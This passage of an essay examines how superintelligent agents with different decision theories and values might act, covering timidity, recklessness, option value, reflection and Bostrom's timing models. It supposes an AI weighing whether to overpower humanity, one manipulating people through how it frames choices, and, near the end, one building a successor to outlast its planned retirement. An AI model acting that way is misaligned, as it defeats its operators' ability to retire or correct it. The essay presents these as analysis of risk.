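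One problem with timidity is that it requires extreme caution even at ordinary odds. Suppose ten billion happy years come close to the upper limit of value. An agent facing a coin flip should then refuse to raise the payoff on heads from ten billion happy years to 10⁸⁰ if doing so adds even one second of misery on tails. Another problem is that remote events can determine what the agent should do. If the universe already contains nearly as much value as it can, relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people achieves almost nothing. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt in *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), and argues that those who reject small chances of enormous payoffs must also decline attractive trade-offs. Other philosophers have challenged the argument from Egypt, which Wilkinson defends in a later paper.

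Recklessness also has problems. The St Petersburg gamble gives 2 units of value with a probability of 1/2, 4 units with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. A reckless agent would want to exchange whatever prize it won for a new ticket, even though the new ticket is no better than the one it started with. It would also give up any finite good for the smallest chance of an infinite one.

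Ignoring small probabilities does not solve the problem. An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold may prefer a chance just above the threshold of saving one life to a chance just below it of saving 10⁸⁰ lives. An online summary of Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* describes a middle position, on which an agent may rationally take long shots or decline them. If this is right, two rational superintelligences could make opposite choices about the same long shot.

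An agent that is unsure which view is right may not be able to stay neutral. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if it uses expected utility to weigh theories of value, any confidence in a reckless theory will make it reckless too. In the evidentialist's wager, large stakes have a similar influence on an agent's choice of decision theory.

Real long shots would also require extremely precise estimates. The switching point for exchanging the 10,000 units is a probability of one in 100 billion. A linear agent that estimates the probability at one in ten billion should refuse if its estimate is more than ten times too high. At such odds, the most likely explanation for an attractive offer may be that someone is deceiving the agent.

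### Who accepts the first offer

Sceptics are right that the linear and logarithmic agents both want resources, as instrumental convergence predicts. Either would take extra units if they were free and would try to improve its chance of winning. But if that chance is between 50% and 92%, they give opposite answers to the first offer of an even split, and a refusal becomes permanent once one side has won.

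Outside that range, the two agents agree. Both accept the split if they have less than an even chance of winning. A superintelligence that is 99.9% sure of defeating humanity would refuse the split whether its value were linear or logarithmic, because it would value the gamble at 9,990 units in the first case and about 9,908 in the second. The bounded agent would value the gamble at 692 units and prefer the split, but only if it were more than 99.9% sure that the humans would keep their word.

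## Waiting before irreversible decisions

Sceptics have a strong reply to all these cases. A superintelligence that is unsure of its philosophy can reflect before doing anything irreversible. If agents with different philosophical priors all begin by waiting, their priors do not change what they do early on.

### What an open option is worth

Economists studied this kind of reasoning in the 1970s. The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment, and credits the idea to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. For example, a government that leaves a wilderness alone this year can still develop it next year, but it can't restore the wilderness after developing it.

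The same reasoning applies to philosophical questions. Suppose an agent could take apart a moon to build computers worth 10 units. Microbes live on the moon, and if their survival matters for its own sake, taking the moon apart would be a net loss of 10 units. The agent can act now, leave the moon alone for good, or spend 1 unit on reflection that will settle whether the microbes' survival matters in this way.

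| Probability that the microbes don't matter | Act now | Never act | Reflect, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −4 | 0 | 2 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 0 | 8.5 |

Without the chance to reflect, the agent at 60% would destroy the microbes and the agent at 30% would spare them. If they can reflect first, both wait. The sceptics' reply is strong because every other agent with a probability between 10% and 90% would also wait.

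The range shrinks as the loss from waiting grows. If waiting to reflect loses 3 units, only agents between 30% and 70% wait, and at a loss of 5 units or more, waiting is never the better choice. Unreliable reflection also shrinks the range. If waiting loses 1 unit but reflection reaches the right answer only 80% of the time, the range is again 30% to 70%. The sceptics' argument therefore holds only if waiting loses little and reflection is reliable. The choice must also remain available, and it may not if a deal is about to expire or a rival is about to commit itself.

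### Who will use the option

Keeping an option open is worth little if nobody will use it well. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes this objection to the argument that people who doubt the future will be good should still try to prevent human extinction, because our descendants can always end civilisation later if things go badly.

The objection is that people in the worst futures are the least likely to want to end them or be able to. Suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10. If our descendants always ended a bad future before it did any harm, survival would be worth 5 on average. If they managed this in only a tenth of bad futures, it would be worth 0.5. The essay concludes that some effort should go into preventing the worst futures in advance. It does not recommend making extinction more likely.

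A superintelligence is in a better position than humanity here. As one commenter on the essay points out, the argument works best when the agent that waits is also the one that will decide, although even that agent might lose its ideals in the meantime. A superintelligence could take precautions to preserve its goals. But its reflection would serve only those goals, and the commenter would not be reassured if an AI bent on making paperclips first reflected on whether to make them green or blue.

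### Leaving decision theory to later systems

Some researchers would postpone work on decision theory. They expect the first powerful AI systems to be only moderately more capable than people, and hope these will help solve the problem before anyone builds stronger ones. In 2018, Michael Cohen went further, giving a superintelligence with the right goals an over 99% chance of securing a good future even if it started out following causal decision theory (CDT). With no rivals yet, it could notice CDT's weaknesses, replace CDT, and prevent anyone from building a challenger.

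Eliezer Yudkowsky agreed that a first system could probably use CDT if it had a limited task and could not freely modify itself. But he denied that a CDT agent would fix all its weaknesses. Suppose a CDT agent must divide $10 with a rival known to refuse any offer below $9.99. The agent offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. Yudkowsky argued that any successor it built would do the same, because CDT treats the rival's policy as unaffected by the choice of successor.

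Cohen replied that the agent would design its successor for the rivals it expected to meet, and that if it prevented rivals from arising, it would never have to play this game. His second point seems right, since starting with the wrong decision theory would probably do little harm to an agent without rivals. But an agent that already has rivals may lose heavily before it finds a better theory.

Wei Dai suggests that an early superintelligence should use its extra computing power only for philosophy until it has looked for flaws in its own decision theory. But even this early thinking can have permanent effects. Dai thinks the superintelligence could do it badly, for example by simulating a rival for so long that the rival gains from committing itself first.

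### The next few steps

Carlsmith accepts much of the case for waiting. He thinks a good future probably depends on the right answers to questions about consciousness, moral status and decision theory. But he thinks we don't need those answers now, or even a procedure we are confident will produce them, as long as we take the next few steps well.

He thinks the most urgent step is to build AI systems that follow instructions and do not turn against people. This takes little philosophy, because it is obvious that a system should not kill everyone or lie about its motives. When a system is unsure about a harder question, it can often ask. Hard cases may also matter less than clear ones. Someone who values life might be unable to say whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but the features that make the case unclear also make it less important.

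Carlsmith argues that philosophical mistakes threaten the whole future only if they lead civilisation permanently down the wrong path. His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing clearly counts as manipulation, but people disagree about emotional rhetoric. A superintelligence could predict and influence human reactions far better than any parent, teacher or advertiser today, so it would constantly face cases that our present concept does not cover.

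A superintelligence might not be able to ask people about an irreversible decision, because the decision could be too complicated for them to understand or there might not be time. Asking could also leave the choice with the system. If it knows that people will approve a plan described one way and object to the same plan described another way, it chooses their answer when it chooses the description.

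Carlsmith is concerned about mistakes about decision theory in conflicts and negotiations, and also about early decisions on settling space or governing the world after advanced AI arrives. These early decisions could become permanent, and AI systems might make many of them in situations that people can't follow.

People might put off decisions about space until AI systems can help them think. The question of what counts as manipulation can't wait that long, because the systems that help people will already be able to manipulate them. Two systems that answer it differently could therefore behave differently as early as their first conversations with people.

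Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to do philosophy in ways that people would endorse from the disposition to do so. He expects a superintelligence to have the ability, so he worries more about the disposition. One commenter is less sure about the ability, and warns that if AI systems overtook people in most fields but lagged in philosophy, it might be too late to stop unless the systems themselves recognised that they were bad at philosophy and understood what that implied.

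### What an agent brings to its reflection

Anthony DiGiovanni objected in 2025 that an agent cannot reflect without some standards for reflecting well, and that the standards it starts with may determine what it concludes.

He illustrates this with a conversation between two copies of an extremely capable AI. The AI shares its makers' goals and has made the world safe, so it has all the time it needs. The copies wonder whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes. The first copy assigns a probability of 0.213 to a certain group of them making decisions the way it does. The second asks why it trusts the principles it used to reach this number. The first answers that they have worked well in the past. The second objects that the first uses those same principles to judge whether something has worked. They consider asking more copies to reflect on this, then realise that they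 are the copies who were supposed to do that.

DiGiovanni uses the term *wisdom concepts* for ideas that help define what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but for which no objective test can clearly show that one view is more correct than another. His examples include rational belief, anthropic reasoning, decision theory, and the standards for good philosophy. An AI that performs well on tasks people can check, and does not aim to overthrow humans, might still approach these ideas in ways its makers would reject on reflection. He warns that handing these questions to such an AI could result in "garbage in, garbage out".

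Even a careful plan to stay open-minded can build in an assumption. Suppose an AI binds itself to do whatever a wiser version of its original self would have wanted, where "wiser" means knowing more but using the same method for setting initial probabilities. If the AI later decides that rational belief doesn't require initial probabilities, it must still do what that version would have wanted, despite having rejected its method.

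In the example of the moon, one agent might give most weight to its intuitions about particular cases and another to simple general principles. After a thousand years of thought, the first might be certain that the microbes matter and the second certain that they don't. Each would think its own reflection had succeeded. They would have acted alike while they waited, but waiting would only have postponed their disagreement.

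DiGiovanni leaves open how much people need to work out about these problems in advance, and suggests that a rough understanding of some of them might be enough.

### Whether reflection leads to agreement

If reflection tends to correct bad starting points, the objection is much weaker. Bentham's Bulldog gives three reasons for optimism in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought. One is that AI systems could do philosophy quickly. It mostly requires thought rather than experiments, so they would not have to wait for laboratory results.

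The essay also compares AI systems with people. Evolution did not select our ancestors for their views on Newcomb's problem, yet people seem to know many things that no test could confirm. We know, for example, that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of age. If general intelligence gave people this ability, it might do the same for AI. The remaining reason is that a world with superintelligence could devote an enormous amount of intellectual labour to designing better ways to do philosophy.

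Bentham's Bulldog describes two such ways. In one, human philosophers grade the reasoning of AI systems, and developers use the grades to improve the systems. The improved systems then grade the next generation, and so on. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and this method relies on that.

The other comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligences to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and math problems, and then ask the best performers about philosophy. If systems that reasoned in very different ways reached the same answer, their agreement would be some evidence for it.

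Shulman's plan might expose sloppy reasoning but could have trouble with the priors that matter most here. CDT and evidential decision theory (EDT) predict the same winnings in Newcomb's problem, so a system following either could predict them perfectly. Agreement between systems would also be weaker evidence if they had all absorbed the same intuitions from human writing.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that reflection might only make an agent's beliefs more consistent, leaving it consistently wrong if it started in the wrong place, and that the ideal follower of Kant may be as good a philosopher as the ideal utilitarian. Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60% that the world could, in principle, build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks such systems would probably at least get closer than people do. That is a good reason for an agent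 to reflect, but not for assuming that two agents will reach the same conclusions.

### The price of waiting

Even if reflection works, an agent has to decide how long to delay for it. Two papers by Nick Bostrom show how much the answer depends on whose interests count.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that each year before humanity settles space wastes stellar energy that could have supported an enormous number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so he concluded that lowering the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

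In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are already alive. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. He compares launching one to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

His simplest model uses two life expectancies. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. If medicine could keep everyone at that risk, they would live another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average.

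Let *x* be the probability that launching a superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years on average, and never launching gives them 40. Launching is better if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If a superintelligence would add only 20 years to those 40, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

People who agree about the risks can still disagree about whether to wait if they differ on whose lives count. Suppose that waiting for a century would reduce the risk from 20% to 10%. If the future could last a billion years and all future lives count, launching now secures 80% of its possible value on average. Waiting secures 90%, minus about one part in ten million for the delay, so waiting is clearly better. If only existing people count, launching now gives them 1,120 more years on average. Waiting gives them about 140, because only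 about 8% of them would survive the century under the model's death rate.

An agent that counts all future lives need not care only about preventing catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) criticises Bostrom's suggestion that people who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their sole priority. Many actions can greatly affect the long-term future in other ways. An agent that waited centuries in order to reduce risk could therefore do harm if it ignored what others made permanent in the meantime.

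### More cautious models

The 97% figure comes from a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom's other models allow people to launch later, after more work on safety. An average person with a remaining life expectancy of 40 years has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, which outweighs the 2.5% chance of dying first. Waiting remains worthwhile for 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. If safety work reduces the risk by only a hundredth each year, the first year's wait raises the chance of success by half a percentage point, so launching immediately is better.

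These results change under other assumptions about value. The figures below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. They all start from a 50% risk, and each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumption | Best delay if risk falls 1% a year | Best delay if risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
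| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year of life adds less than the last | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

In all four versions, the recommendation is to wait several years when safety improves quickly. When it improves slowly, the recommendations range from launching immediately to waiting almost three decades. No one could establish by measurement that a year of life in the next century should count for less than one today.

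Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off. This usually favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long. But if living far beyond 70 adds little value, as some people think, the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects that view because he thinks its appeal comes from the poor health that people now associate with old age.

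In his more detailed models, safety improves fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself. It is often best in these models to reach that stage quickly and then pause. In one scenario, the best pause is about 1.3 years whether the initial risk is 20% or 50%. If developers can also test the system, the option to wait is valuable because the tests provide information. They then do better to follow a rule than to fix a date, launching soon if the system passes and working longer if it fails. Under the best rule in that scenario, they wait an average of 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1%, but 7.3 years if it was 80%.

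Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military projects, lead governments to build oppressive enforcement systems, or become a permanent ban. He also leaves out considerations he calls "arcane", including simulations, anthropic reasoning, and alternatives to causal decision theory. An agent that took these into account might reach a different conclusion.

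### Whose lives and whose consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), strongly criticises Bostrom's paper for considering only people who are alive today. Bostrom says he is examining one perspective and leaving others for later. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom put forward reckless conclusions and then disown them if anyone objects, and argues that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

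Häggström also argues that the models leave out what people want. Many people care about future generations, and he suspects, without survey evidence, that most would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence, and points out that Bostrom does not mention consent.

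Häggström is alarmed that an immediate launch is the best choice in some of the models even at a 95% risk. In the basic timing model, this holds only if waiting would not make the launch safer. If safety work reduced the risk by a tenth each year, the best choice in that model would be to wait 15.5 years. His objection about consent is harder to answer, because a gain in average life expectancy does not give anyone the right to impose the risk on everybody else.

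### An agent that could build its successor

Both of Bostrom's papers are about choices that people face. An AI system deciding whether to build a more capable successor would face a similar choice, because the successor might not share its goals. Suppose the system expects its operators to retire it in a year, while a successor with the same goals could pursue them for 20 years. If the system wants as many years as possible spent on those goals, it should build the successor immediately as long as the risk that the successor won't share them is below 1 − 1/20, or 95%. A system that cared about the next billion years, and expected to have another chance to build the successor, would wait much longer to make it slightly safer.

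The system could not avoid the question by reflecting first, because it would have to decide how long to reflect. For a fast system, a week of reflection might make little difference on either of Bostrom's ways of counting lives. The choice between them would matter more if the system also needed years of safety tests, or had to wait for people to understand its conclusions and agree to them.
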